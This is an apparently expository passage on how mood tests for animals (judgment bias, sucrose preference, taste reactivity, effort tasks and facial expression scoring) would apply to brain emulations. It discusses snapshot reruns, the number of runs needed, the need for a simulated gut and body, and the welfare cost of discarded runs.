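With an emulation, the experimenter could collect that first choice many times by rerunning the emulation from a snapshot, a saved copy of the full state of the emulation, its virtual body and its surroundings.

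1. Train the emulation until it reliably tells the two cues apart.
2. Save a snapshot.
3. Present one ambiguous cue, and record the choice and how long it took.
4. Stop the run before the emulation finds out whether the choice paid.
5. Restore the snapshot and repeat from step 3, with new random noise.

The run ends before the experimenter has to decide whether to reward an ambiguous choice. The testing also cannot gradually change the emulation's mood, which Kremer and colleagues suspect may happen in cows.

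To test a mood treatment, the experimenter would run two copies of the trained emulation, one in a furnished cage and one in a bare cage, say for a week. The experimenter would then give each copy a few reminder trials with the trained cues, save it again and test it. Brilot and colleagues put every starling through both kinds of housing because the birds differed so much from one another, but this gave the birds time to learn. Using two copies keeps the comparison within one individual, and neither copy has met an ambiguous cue before the test.

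The snapshot has to include everything that affects the next choice:

- **Synaptic strengths.** The lasting strengths of the connections between neurons store what the emulation has learned about the cues.
- **Short-lived synaptic states.** A synapse that has just been active may respond more strongly or more weakly for anything from a fraction of a second to minutes. The snapshot also needs each neuron's voltage and any signals on their way between neurons.
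- **Neuromodulators.** Their levels, and the current sensitivity of the receptors they act on, probably carry part of the mood.
- **Hormones.** Stress hormones outlast the event that released them. Roelofs and colleagues waited about 20 minutes after a pig's training session before taking saliva, so that cortisol had time to peak.
- **The virtual body.** Posture, fatigue and stomach contents matter, especially since hunger can make an animal look optimistic.
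- **The surroundings.** These include the positions of the levers, any sound still playing, and the full state of any other emulated animal in the cage.

Leaving part of the emulation's state out of a snapshot could hide the effect the experimenter is looking for. Suppose the software doesn't save hormone levels and resets them to a standard value whenever it restores a snapshot. The copy from the bare cage and the copy from the furnished cage would then start each test with the same stress hormone levels. If those hormones had made the bare-cage copy pessimistic, the test would show no difference between the two.

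Engineers can check that a snapshot is complete by letting the original run continue for a few minutes after saving it, then restoring the snapshot and running it with the same inputs and random numbers. On hardware that always does its arithmetic in the same order, the two runs should match spike for spike. If they don't, the snapshot is probably missing something.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the emulation's true rate of choosing the large-reward lever after the middle cue is *p*, and the experimenter estimates it from *n* runs. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

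√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If an emulation's true rate of choosing the lever is 0.5, the standard error of the rate measured over 10 runs is 0.16. An emulation that chose the lever in five of 10 runs could easily have a true rate of 0.3 or 0.7. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to 0.05.

Comparing two conditions takes many more runs. Suppose a bare cage lowers the true rate from 0.5 to 0.4. With ten runs in each condition, the expected difference is a single choice. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of runs needed in each condition is

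*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

Detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 would take about 90 runs per condition, while detecting one from 0.5 to 0.45 would take about 1,560.

If each run lasts 30 seconds, the time the pigs were given to choose a box, 770 runs take almost six and a half hours of subjective time. At the Fudan simulation's speed of 1/120 of real time, that would take one machine 32 days, though the runs could be spread over many machines. Restoring doesn't shorten the training, but the emulation only has to go through it once.

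### Noise, individuals and novelty

Software usually gets its randomness from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. With the same seed, a restored emulation makes the same choice every time, so 385 runs give no more information than one. The experimenter therefore has to change the seed for each run.

The amount of noise, which engineers set, also affects how often an emulation chooses each lever. Suppose an emulation leans slightly toward the small-reward lever. With almost no noise it will choose that lever nearly every time, and with a great deal of noise only about half the time. The engineers would need to base the noise level on recordings from living neurons and keep it the same in both conditions.

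Even with new noise, every run from a snapshot starts with the same recent history, such as a large reward on the last trial. Roelofs and colleagues made sure that ambiguous tones followed large-reward and small-reward trials equally often, in case the last trial affected what a pig expected next. It would be better to save snapshots at several points, after both kinds of trial and at different levels of hunger, and divide the runs among them.

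Running one emulation many times measures that individual precisely but gives no information about others. Suppose true rates vary between individuals with a standard deviation of 0.15. If an experimenter runs one emulation 200 times to estimate the average across individuals, the standard error is still about 0.15. If the 200 runs come from 20 emulations of different brains, the standard error is about 0.05.

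A study with eight pigs in each group found that pigs with a low birth weight were more pessimistic than their normal-weight siblings. Roelofs and colleagues later started with about 20 in each group and found no difference between the groups, but large differences between individuals within each group. They suggest that the earlier study may by chance have included some unusually pessimistic small pigs, though its pigs also lived in different social groups. Testing a thousand copies of one pig would not have protected either study from this problem, because the copies would not show how much pigs differ from one another.

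Noise can also change the result of a mood treatment. Two copies of one emulation could spend a week in identical bare cages and come out in different moods because different noise led to different events. To learn how bare cages usually affect even this one individual, the experimenter would have to run the whole week several times with different noise.

A restored emulation also always hears the ambiguous tone for the first time, whereas a living animal has usually heard it several times by the end of testing. Anxious animals often avoid unfamiliar things, so a stressed emulation might refuse to press because the tone is strange rather than because it expects something bad. The 2016 review by Roelofs and colleagues describes an extreme case, in which peccaries (wild, pig-like animals) learned the meanings of a whistle and a horn and then heard a bell. A bell is not halfway between a whistle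 and a horn, so the experiment may have measured only how the animals reacted to a new sound.

Hintze and colleagues look for a graded response as a safeguard. If a subject chooses the optimistic response more often as the cue gets closer to the good one, it must be relating the cue to what it has learned. But fear of novelty could still make optimistic responses less frequent for all the ambiguous cues. A tone from beyond the good end of the trained range would be an extra check, because it is just as unfamiliar as an in-between tone but gives no reason to expect a worse outcome. If stress makes the emulation avoid that tone as well, fear of novelty is the likelier explanation.

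Researchers would also have to compare the emulation with the right animal data. An average over several weeks of testing reflects what the animals learned along the way, while a restored emulation produces only first responses. The closest match is the animals' first test session, which Roelofs and colleagues analyzed separately for their pigs.

### Discarded runs

Each run is a short stretch of experience, if the emulation experiences anything, and the operators then discard it. Most runs would probably be mild, since the emulation just hears a tone and presses a lever. But every run starts from the saved state. If the emulation was hungry when the experimenter saved it, it will be hungry at the start of all 385 runs. If the snapshot was taken after a week meant to make it miserable, any misery that week caused will also be present at the start of every run. People may disagree about how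 to add up harm across copies, but they would still need to know the number of runs.

Restoring an earlier snapshot removes the memory of a bad episode without undoing the episode. A patient who wakes during surgery and then gets a drug that erases the memory was still in pain. Similarly, if operators restore an emulation to the day before a week of unpredictable shocks, it will behave as if the week had never happened, and no later mood test will detect the shocks. Only the operators' records will show what happened, so they need to log every run, including the ones they discard.

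## The sucrose preference test and the need for a simulated gut

The sucrose preference test requires almost no training, while a judgment bias test requires days or weeks. A rat or mouse gets two bottles, one of plain water and one of slightly sweetened water, and the experimenter later weighs both to measure how much the animal drank from each. Most rodents drink mainly from the sweet bottle. If stressed animals show a weaker preference for it than unstressed ones, researchers usually conclude that the stressed animals have anhedonia.

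*Effects of Serotonin Transporter Genotype and (Un)Predictable Maternal Separation* describes a careful version of the test. Each rat lived alone with two bottles of water for three days. Over the next eight days, one bottle contained sugar every other day, at concentrations rising from 0.25 to 1 percent. The experimenters switched the bottles' positions between test days because a rat may prefer one side of its cage.

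The score is

preference = (sucrose solution drunk / all fluid drunk) × 100.

A rat that drinks 12 ml of sucrose solution and 4 ml of water has a sucrose preference of 75 percent, because sucrose solution makes up 12 of the 16 ml it drank. A score of 50 percent means it doesn't care which bottle it drinks from. If the rat later drinks 6 ml of sucrose solution and 4 ml of water, its preference has fallen to 60 percent. But if it drinks 6 ml of sucrose solution and 2 ml of water, its preference is still 75 percent, although it drank half as much sucrose as before. The formula is meant to cancel out changes in how much an animal drinks overall, so the score also stays the same when an animal loses interest in both drinks equally.

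Thirst doesn't cancel out completely either. If thirst makes the first rat drink an extra 6 ml from each bottle, the totals are 18 ml and 10 ml, and its preference drops to 64 percent without any loss of pleasure. Researchers therefore need to report both volumes and the percentage.

### From Katz to Willner

*Animal Model of Depression* (Katz, 1982) introduced the test to depression research. Over three weeks, Katz exposed rats to electric shocks, swims in water at 4°C, and 40-hour periods without food or water. A day or two after the last stressor, the rats were given a sweet solution overnight. In one experiment, unstressed rats drank an average of 43.8 ml of saccharin solution and stressed rats drank 14.0 ml. Stressed rats given daily injections of the antidepressant imipramine drank 20.8 ml. Katz argued that because saccharin has no calories, the stressed rats' lower intake could not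 directly reflect a change in how they regulated calories.

The rats also had a bottle of tap water. Applied to Katz's group averages, the formula gives a preference of 68 percent for unstressed rats, 48 percent for stressed rats and 52 percent for stressed rats on imipramine. The drug raised saccharin drinking by half but hardly changed the preference. In another experiment, Katz replaced the saccharin solution with distilled water, and stress still reduced drinking from that bottle, from 32.1 to 15.8 ml. Some of the original effect was therefore probably a general drop in drinking.

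Paul Willner's group replaced the severe stressors with weeks of milder ones, such as tilted cages and damp bedding. *The chronic mild stress (CMS) model of depression* (Willner, 2016) reports that the rats' preference for weak sugar or saccharin solutions fell over several weeks. Two to four weeks of an antidepressant restored it, but one week was not enough. In untreated rats, the loss of preference lasted more than two weeks after the stress ended. We would expect a mood to build up and persist in this way, unlike a brief reaction to the latest stressor.

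### A large effect with several possible causes

*Reliability of sucrose preference testing* (Berrio, Hestehave and Kalliokoski, 2024) combined 171 experiments that compared stressed rats with unstressed ones after no more than six hours without food or water. Stressed rats consumed less of the sweet solution, by 1.44 standard deviations (95 percent interval 1.27 to 1.61). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen unstressed rat would consume more than a randomly chosen stressed one about 85 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for better and worse conditions in judgment bias tests is 56 percent. In 12 experiments, antidepressants raised stressed rats' consumption by 1.85 standard deviations.

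The true effect is probably smaller. Small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, as they would if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Differences between the experiments, rather than chance, account for 79 percent of the variation in their results. Only 16 percent of the studies reported switching the bottles' positions during the test, and of those that Berrio and colleagues checked for reporting quality, only 5 percent mentioned blinding the people who took the measurements to which animals had been stressed.

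The effect of stress was less than half as large with saccharin as with sugar, though only 14 experiments used saccharin. Berrio and colleagues suggest that calories may explain the difference, but rats may also like the usual saccharin solution so much that stress makes less difference. The effect was also smaller in experiments that divided sucrose intake by body weight, but not in the five that reported intake both ways for the same rats.

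The oldest objection to the sucrose preference test concerns body weight. In *Sucrose consumption as an hedonic measure following chronic unpredictable mild stress* (1995), stressed rats drank less sugar solution than unstressed rats, but the difference disappeared after correction for weight. Younger rats that weighed the same as the stressed rats drank about as much. *Chronic mild stress and sucrose consumption* (1996) separated stress from hunger by giving one group the full six weeks of stress, which included periods without food, a second group only those periods, and a third group everything else. Sucrose intake fell only in the two groups that went without food, and preference did not differ among the groups.

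Willner replies that many later experiments found reduced sucrose drinking without weight loss, or after correcting for it, and that antidepressants typically restore the drinking but not the weight. He adds that the critics' rats weighed over 20 percent less than unstressed animals, an extreme loss. According to *Chronic mild stress paradigm as a rat model of depression* (Strekalova, Liu and colleagues, 2022), rats that keep their preference under stress show similar weight changes to those that lose it. This is good evidence that weight isn't the main reason some stressed rats score lower than others. But it doesn't show that mood is the reason, because the two groups would also weigh about the same if their scores differed only by chance.

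Many laboratories also withhold food or water just before the test so that the animals drink enough in an hour to measure. Of the studies that Berrio and colleagues screened, 73.5 percent did this for more than 12 hours. Each extra hour of deprivation was associated with an effect 0.03 standard deviations larger, so five hours corresponded to about the same difference as a week of stress. This is a correlation across laboratories and explains only 3 percent of the variation, but the deprivation is easy to avoid.

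It is not obvious why fasting should exaggerate anhedonia. Markov (2022), in *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, points out that hungry animals normally find sugar more pleasant, so hunger should hide a loss of pleasure. Thirst could have the opposite effect, because a thirsty rat may drink plain water before turning to the sweet bottle.

Some laboratories can't reproduce the basic result. Markov describes an experiment on 246 rats in which sucrose drinking rose after two weeks of stress, and a second attempt with 146 rats that found no significant change. Willner surveyed 170 laboratories that had published work with his method. Of the 71 that replied, 75 percent called it reliable and 4 percent could not reproduce its usual effects. The survey left out laboratories that had tried the method but published nothing.

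Some failures of the test have ordinary causes. Strekalova and colleagues explain that a bottle filled with cold tap water can leak as it warms, because the air inside expands and pushes liquid out. Sugar stored near chemicals can pick up a smell that rats dislike. In several of the studies they review, stressed rats had sucrose preferences of only 33 to 35 percent. A rat that gets no pleasure from sugar should be indifferent to it and score about 50 percent, so these rats were probably avoiding the sweet bottle.

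### Do depressed people enjoy sugar less?

Neville and colleagues cite research in which depressed people showed no reduced preference for sucrose over water. Markov reports similar findings, including evidence that depressed people tend to rate strong sugar solutions as more pleasant than healthy people do. If low mood dulled the pleasure of sweetness, depressed people should enjoy sugar less.

The human evidence is weaker than these summaries suggest. *Taste dysfunction as a predictor of depression in schizophrenia* combined four studies with 222 participants. Depressed people found sugar solutions 0.53 standard deviations less pleasant, but the interval ran from 1.11 lower to 0.05 higher, which is consistent with anything from a large loss of pleasure to none.

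People with anhedonia may also taste sugar less well. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* tested 61 people and found that those with high anhedonia needed a stronger solution to notice the sugar. Rats could have a similar problem, since many laboratories use a 1 percent solution and Markov lists estimates of rats' taste threshold as high as 0.5 percent. Testing several concentrations helps separate a weak sense of taste from a loss of pleasure, because an animal that tastes sugar less well but still enjoys it should prefer a stronger solution.

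Willner argues that the human comparison may be unfair. Sweet drinks have a smell, and smell matters more to rodents than to people, and there is evidence that depressed people enjoy smells less. But *Sadness might isolate you in a non-smelling world* describes conflicting findings on how pleasant depressed people find odors. Willner also suggests that a sugary drink is a bigger event in a laboratory rat's life than a taste test is in a person's, which seems right.

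The human version of the test also differs in that people don't swallow. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (Sabherwal, Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes them holding each solution in their mouths for five seconds and then spitting it out. Rats swallow, and often go on drinking for hours, so the human results provide almost no information about the part of sugar's reward that comes after swallowing.

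### Reward after swallowing

In *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling*, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues (2008) studied mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. At first these mice showed no preference for sugar water over plain water. The experimenters then gave them water on one side of the cage and sugar solution on the other, in separate sessions. When both sides later offered only water, the mice drank more on the side where the sugar had been. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, did not have this effect on them. Sugar also raised dopamine in a brain region involved in reward, even though the mice couldn't taste it.

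Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues (2020) traced a route for this signal in *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*. They gave normal mice a choice between a glucose solution (600 millimoles per liter) and a solution of the sweetener acesulfame K (30 millimoles per liter). The mice drank about equally from both at first, but almost only glucose after 48 hours.

Glucose activated neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a brainstem region that receives signals from the internal organs, but the sweetener did not. Glucose delivered straight into the gut also activated them. The signal traveled from the gut to the brainstem through the vagus nerve, and cutting the nerve below the diaphragm stopped the brainstem response. Blocking the output of these neurons prevented mice from learning to prefer sugar to sweetener. Artificially activating the same neurons while mice drank a less preferred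 solution led the mice to prefer it.

In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022), Kelly Buchanan and colleagues used light to silence a type of sensor cell in the upper intestine of mice, and the mice stopped preferring sugar to sucralose. The vagus nerve may not be the only route for such signals from the gut to the brain, however. In 1996 Anthony Sclafani and François Lucas cut the nerve's abdominal branches in rats, and the rats still learned to prefer flavors paired with carbohydrate infusions.

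These findings probably matter less for an ordinary sucrose preference test than they seem to, because Tan's glucose solution contained about 11 grams of sugar per 100 ml, roughly ten times as much as the usual 1 percent solution. A rat that drinks 12 ml of 1 percent sucrose gets about half a kilocalorie. At that strength, taste may account for most of the preference, though the gut could still contribute over a long test.

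### What happens to an emulation with no gut

Suppose engineers emulate a mouse's brain accurately and give its virtual body a tongue but no working gut. Sugar tastes sweet, but no nutrients follow. The living mouse may have been drawn to sweetness partly because it had learned that calories usually follow it. The emulation could gradually unlearn that association.

As an illustration, let the value of a sweet drink be *T* + *G*, where *T* is the value of the taste and *G* is the learned expectation of calories. If each drink that brings no calories removes a fraction *a* of that expectation, the value after *n* drinks is

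*T* + *G*(1 − *a*)ⁿ.

With *T* = 0.4, *G* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.1, the value falls from 1 to about 0.47 after 20 drinks. The emulation would then probably choose the sweet bottle less often. An experimenter who had stressed the emulation during those drinks would see what looked like anhedonia, although its mood might not have changed.

Nobody knows how far the preference would fade. Rats readily choose saccharin over water although it has no calories, which suggests that *T* alone can sustain a strong preference. But those rats got nutrients from their food. An emulation with no gut would get no nutrients from anything it swallowed, and no healthy animal has lived like that.

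The experimenter could detect the fading by running an unstressed copy from the same snapshot with the same drinks. If both copies lose their preference equally, stress is not the cause. This control would prevent a false alarm, but the test could still miss low mood because the copies may have little preference left to lose.

An emulation needs more than a calorie signal, because the test also depends on normal hunger and thirst.

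| What the virtual gut and body must supply | Role in a living rodent | Likely result if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrient sensing in the upper intestine | Distinguishes sugar from calorie-free sweetener | The emulation learns that sweetness brings nothing |
| Vagal input to the brainstem | Carries signals about nutrients and fullness | The brain gets little benefit from the virtual gut |
| Hunger hormones, such as ghrelin | Make food more attractive when the stomach is empty | Sugar is equally attractive before and after a meal |
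| Satiety signals, such as stomach stretch and the hormones CCK and GLP-1 | Slow drinking and end it | The emulation keeps drinking, so the volumes mean little |
| Water balance | Produces thirst | The emulation drinks almost no plain water |

The last row matters because the formula divides sucrose intake by total intake. An emulation that is never thirsty might drink 12 ml of sucrose and no water, for a preference of 100 percent. If low mood then cut its sucrose drinking to 2 ml, its preference would still be 100 percent.

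Engineers probably don't need to simulate digestion in chemical detail. They could calculate how quickly sugar leaves the stomach and give the emulated brain the vagal activity and hormone levels that researchers have measured in living animals. The delays between drinking and these signals have to be realistic, since the emulation must learn which drink brought the nutrients. If nutrient signals turn out to reach the brain by routes other than the vagus nerve, engineers will have to add those too.

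Repeating Tan's experiment would be a good check. An emulated mouse with a working gut should drink glucose and sweetener about equally at first, and strongly prefer glucose within two days. This shift should be much weaker or absent when the virtual vagal input is switched off. The check is harmless, but two simulated days would take 240 real days at the Fudan simulation's speed of 1/120 of real time.

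In Eon Systems' virtual fly, sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, which drive the neurons that extend the mouthparts. Nothing in the model represents hunger or fullness. Weakening the taste neurons would make the fly feed less, but this would be a loss of taste rather than anhedonia. Anhedonia requires an internal state whose changes alter how rewarding the same sugar is, and this model has no such state.

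### The cost of a sweet drink

The test itself does little harm to the subject, which can drink from either bottle or neither and is not punished for its choice. Taking away food and water beforehand makes the procedure harsher, because a day without water is unpleasant for a rat and presumably would be for an emulation with working thirst.

This deprivation is unnecessary. Berrio and colleagues found that the rats had food and water right up to the test in 65 percent of the experiments they analyzed. They recommend ending fasting altogether and measuring drinking for at least 12 hours, preferably including the night, when rats drink most. This is kinder to the rats and makes the results easier to interpret.

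A less obvious drawback of the test is that experimenters often house rats alone for it, because it is hard to tell how much each rat drinks from a shared bottle. Emulated rats could stay together, since software could record every sip each one takes.

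## Liking, wanting and effort: separate measures of anhedonia

A rat that drinks less sugar water may enjoy the taste less, or it may enjoy it as much as before but be less inclined to walk to the bottle. The sucrose preference test can't separate these explanations, because the rat has to approach the spout and lick it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* makes this objection to nearly every test that relies on voluntary eating or drinking.

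Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, divide reward into three parts: liking, the pleasure a reward gives; wanting, the motivation to get it; and learning which events predict it. They put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks, which Paul and Mendl explain as a sign that the animal may not consciously feel either.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues assumed that liking and wanting always went together. The leading theory at the time, from the neuroscientist Roy Wise, was that dopamine produces pleasure. Animals given dopamine-blocking drugs work less for food, and Wise concluded that they no longer enjoyed it. To test his conclusion, researchers needed a measure of pleasure that didn't require the animal to go and get anything.

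### Scoring a rat's reactions to a taste

Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren had published such a measure, the taste reactivity test, in 1978. Grill (2014) wrote in *Ingestive Classics* that they developed it partly because animals that would not approach food had been impossible to study properly.

In Berridge and Robinson's version, a surgeon implants a thin tube that opens beside the rat's upper molars. About a week later, the experimenter puts the rat in a clear chamber and pumps a milliliter of sugar solution or bitter quinine into its mouth over one minute. A mirror under the floor reflects the rat's face into a video camera, and someone scores the recording in slow motion.

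Sugar mostly makes rats stick out their tongues, either rhythmically or to one side, and lick their paws. Quinine makes them gape, rub their chins, wash their faces and flail their forelimbs. The scorer counts the first group as liking reactions and the second as disliking reactions. Because some movements last much longer than others, two seconds of rhythmic tongue movements count as one reaction, as do five seconds of paw licking.

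Rats' liking reactions seem to reflect how pleasant a drink is to the rat, and not only how sweet it tastes. Hunger increases these reactions to sugar, and hungry people rate sugar as more pleasant but not sweeter.

### Liking without wanting, and the reverse

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. They kept only rats that refused all food, and fed them through a stomach tube. Twelve refused food throughout the taste tests. Eight of the 12 had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region deep in the forebrain. Three of those eight had lost more than 99 percent both there and in the nucleus accumbens, a nearby region also involved in reward.

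These rats would have starved with food in front of them, but they reacted to sugar about as much as control rats did, and more to strong sugar solutions than to weak ones. The eight with the greatest losses in the neostriatum had more liking reactions than the controls, 5.9 on average against 3.3. The experiment had too few animals to rule out a small loss of pleasure, and only three rats had almost no dopamine in both regions, but a large loss of pleasure is unlikely. Berridge and Robinson conclude that liking doesn't require dopamine, but accept that dopamine may normally play some part in it.

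Extra dopamine increases wanting but, again, does not change liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raises the dopamine between their neurons by 70 percent. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, the mutants left the start box sooner than normal mice, paused less and took a more direct route. When the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, the mutants showed no more liking than normal mice.

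Opioids do change liking, at least in some parts of the brain. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected a drug that activates opioid receptors into the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the forebrain. Near the region's inner edge, the drug raised liking reactions to a weak sugar solution to 173 percent of their usual level. Farther out, it lowered them to 61 percent. The decrease is less certain than the increase, because a comparison of all the drugs tested at the outer site found no significant effect. At the inner site, the drug had no effect until the rats tasted sugar, so it seems to amplify the pleasure of a taste rather than trigger the reactions directly. Researchers have found similar small sites in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum (another forebrain region), two areas of the cortex and the brainstem.

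Some evidence still links dopamine to pleasure. Rats lick in bursts, and many researchers treat longer bursts as a sign that a drink tastes better. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that blocking one family of dopamine receptors shortens the bursts, as diluting the sugar does. Berridge and Robinson reply that a rat has to keep returning to the spout, so even licking depends on wanting. That seems reasonable, but it makes burst length hard to use as evidence for either side. Dopamine activity can also change with pleasantness without causing it. In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, rats learned to associate sugar with illness, and their dopamine neurons' response to sugar changed accordingly.

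These experiments show that liking and wanting can change independently after a lesion, a mutation or an injection. None of them was designed to alter an animal's mood, so they don't show which of the two low mood reduces.

### Rats without a forebrain

The most serious objection to the taste reactivity test is that a rat doesn't need a forebrain to pass it. Grill and Norgren, in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, studied decerebrate rats, whose brainstems had been surgically disconnected from the forebrain. These rats made no spontaneous movements except grooming, but they reacted to tastes much as intact rats do. Human babies born without most of the forebrain also make faces at sweet and bitter tastes. If the brainstem can produce these reactions by itself, they may be reflexes, and the normal reactions of the rats without dopamine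 might show only that their brainstems still worked.

Berridge and Robinson reply that the brainstem produces the movements, but in an intact animal the forebrain influences which ones occur. For example, damage to the ventral pallidum makes rats gape at sugar. *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice* adds that neurons in the back of this region fire faster when liking reactions are stronger.

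Learning is a more direct test of whether the forebrain controls a rat's reaction to a taste. An intact rat that gets sick after a sweet drink will gape the next time it tastes that drink. In Grill and Norgren's *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, decerebrate rats accepted or rejected a taste depending on how hungry they were, but did not learn to reject one that had been followed by illness. A learned aversion is therefore good evidence that the forebrain is in control, which a change with hunger doesn't prove.

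Berridge and Robinson therefore gave some of their dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet drink, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, the rats' liking reactions had dropped and their disliking reactions had risen, about as much as in the controls. The rats' forebrains were evidently still influencing the reactions, which answers the objection for this experiment.

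The test doesn't settle where pleasure arises. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* cites decerebrate rats as evidence that the brainstem contributes to liking. Berridge and Robinson think decerebrate rats almost certainly feel nothing when they react, and don't claim that the test measures conscious pleasure in any animal.

### How hard an animal will work

Effort tasks measure wanting. On a progressive ratio schedule, each reward takes more work than the last. A mouse might have to press a lever once for the first pellet, four times for the second and seven times for the third. The tenth pellet would take 28 presses, for a total of 145. The mouse's breakpoint is the largest number of presses it makes for a single pellet before giving up. The mutant mice with extra dopamine have higher breakpoints than normal mice when they are underfed, but not when they have had as much food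 as they want.

John Salamone and his colleagues let rats choose between pressing a lever repeatedly for food they preferred and eating ordinary chow from the floor. In another version, the rats could climb a barrier to reach a large amount of food or walk to a smaller amount. Rats with reduced dopamine function chose the easier option more often. *Putting desire on a budget* explains that changing dopamine did not alter which food the rats preferred when neither food took much work.

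The pattern resembles a loss of motivation without a loss of pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes another example, in which animals with an excess of one type of dopamine receptor were less willing to work for a reward but showed normal liking reactions.

An effort task alone can't establish that pleasure is intact, however. Suppose one arm of a maze holds one free pellet and the other holds four pellets behind a barrier. Each pellet is worth *v* to the rat, and climbing costs it *c*. Climbing is worthwhile if

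4*v* − *c* > *v*, which is the same as 3*v* > *c*.

If a pellet is worth 1 and the effort of climbing subtracts 2, the rat climbs. It will stop if the value of a pellet falls below 0.67, or if the effort subtracts more than 3. In both cases the experimenter sees only that the rat has stopped climbing.

The usual check is to remove the barrier. A rat that then goes to the four pellets still remembers where they are and prefers more food to less. But a rat that values food half as much as before will also choose the four pellets, because four are worth more than one whenever *v* is positive. Changing the height of the barrier or the number of pellets doesn't solve the problem, because halving the value of food has the same effect on every such choice as doubling the rat's aversion to climbing.

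The experimenter needs other evidence about how much the rat values food or how much effort deters it. One option is to test whether the rat will climb the same barrier to reach another rat. It should be less willing to climb if effort now deters it more, but as willing as before if only food has lost its value. Low mood might reduce the value of both food and company, though, so it would still be worth measuring liking reactions to the food.

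Neville, Mendl and colleagues (2023), in *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states*, recommend fitting mathematical models to separate the different causes that can lie behind a single choice. They cite evidence that effort deters depressed people more than other people, and that an antidepressant reduced this deterrent effect in healthy volunteers. Since it is unclear whether depressed people enjoy sugar any less, effort tasks are probably better than sweet tastes for detecting low mood. Sabherwal and colleagues list effort choices among the ten kinds of task that exist in comparable forms for rodents and people.

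### Reading the faces of mice

A mouse's facial expressions may show more than its tongue movements do. In 2020 Nejc Dolensek and colleagues filmed mice as they received sugar, tail shocks and other stimuli, and trained software to tell the resulting expressions apart. Neville and colleagues call the work impressive, but point out that the software only classifies expressions and doesn't explain how the brain produces them. *The COMBO window*, a 2024 paper about a brain implant, reports the same expressions in response to sugar and quinine in all three mice filmed.

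Chen, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Valence Code*, held mice by the head on a floating ball and gave them sugar, weak salt solution, a bitter solution or a tail shock. They trained a neural network on 29,100 images of faces from 10 mice. On trials not used in training, the network identified the stimulus 93 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent when they shuffled the data. The ears were especially informative. The results were similar when the solutions arrived through a tube in the cheek, so the network was probably not just detecting licking.

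They then injected mice with alcohol or lithium chloride and compared the mice's faces with typical positive and negative expressions. Over the next half hour, the faces of mice given alcohol came to look more like the positive expression, and those of mice given lithium chloride more like the negative one. This gradual change is closer to mood than a reaction to a few drops of sugar is, but half an hour is much shorter than the weeks over which stress acts.

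Holding a mouse by the head may affect its expression. Le Moëne and Larsson (2023), in *A New Tool for Quantifying Mouse Facial Expressions*, avoided this by filming mice that could move freely. The mice opened their eyes wider for pleasant tastes and gentle touch, and narrowed them for bitter tastes and pain.

The software also may not recognize emotions at all. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a review from September 2026, points out that pain and the tastes of sugar and quinine are not obviously emotions, although they share some features with emotions. A program that can tell sugar from quinine has learned what the mouse is tasting. To test whether it can also detect mood, researchers would have to show it the faces of stressed and unstressed mice tasting the same thing.

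### Faces, muscles and fatigue in an emulation

Judging from the animal experiments, an emulated mouse would need taste neurons, the brainstem circuits that control licking and gaping, and a virtual tongue, jaw and forepaws to take the taste reactivity test. Instead of simulating the tongue and jaw, the experimenter could record the motor neurons that would move them. Software could activate the taste neurons directly, so the test would not require surgery. The taste would be harmless, though quinine would be briefly unpleasant.

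Facial expressions need to be simulated in more detail. *Beyond the three-chamber test* describes rodents' facial muscles as weakly developed, so their expressions are slight. Small errors in the virtual ears or whiskers could hide them. Software trained on videos of living mice might also misread a computer-generated face.

Engineers might use a ready-made controller for the mouth, as Eon Systems did for its virtual fly's legs. If the controller always licked at sweet tastes and gaped at bitter ones, the emulation would appear to like sugar whatever was happening in the rest of its brain. An accurate brainstem attached to a badly modeled forebrain would have nearly the same problem. The illness test would expose both faults. After the experimenter pairs a sweet taste with simulated sickness, the emulation should start to gape at that taste. If it doesn't, its earlier liking reactions are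 not evidence of pleasure. The test makes the emulation sick a few times, so the experimenter should run it only as often as necessary.

Effort tasks require a body that gets tired, though not a face. Suppose a living mouse's aversion to climbing the barrier is 2, with 1.5 from bodily strain and 0.5 from the brain's own reluctance. If low mood adds 1.5, the total is 3.5 and the mouse stops climbing for the extra three pellets. In an emulation that never tires, the same low mood raises the aversion only from 0.5 to 2, and the emulation goes on climbing. On a progressive ratio schedule, it might press the lever until the session ended and look highly motivated, despite a mood that would have stopped a living mouse.

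The score could also drift, just as sugar preference might in an emulation with no gut. An emulation that never tires would gradually learn this and climb more each day. An experimenter could mistake the increase for a recovery in mood, but here too, an unstressed copy would reveal the mistake.

Too much fatigue causes the opposite error, since the emulation gives up early and looks depressed. Engineers could adjust the virtual muscles until an unstressed emulation slows down and gives up at about the same points as unstressed living mice. They would have to do this before any mood test and then leave the settings alone, or they could accidentally remove the effect they were looking for.

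Combining the tests makes it easier to tell a change in the emulated brain from a fault in the virtual body.

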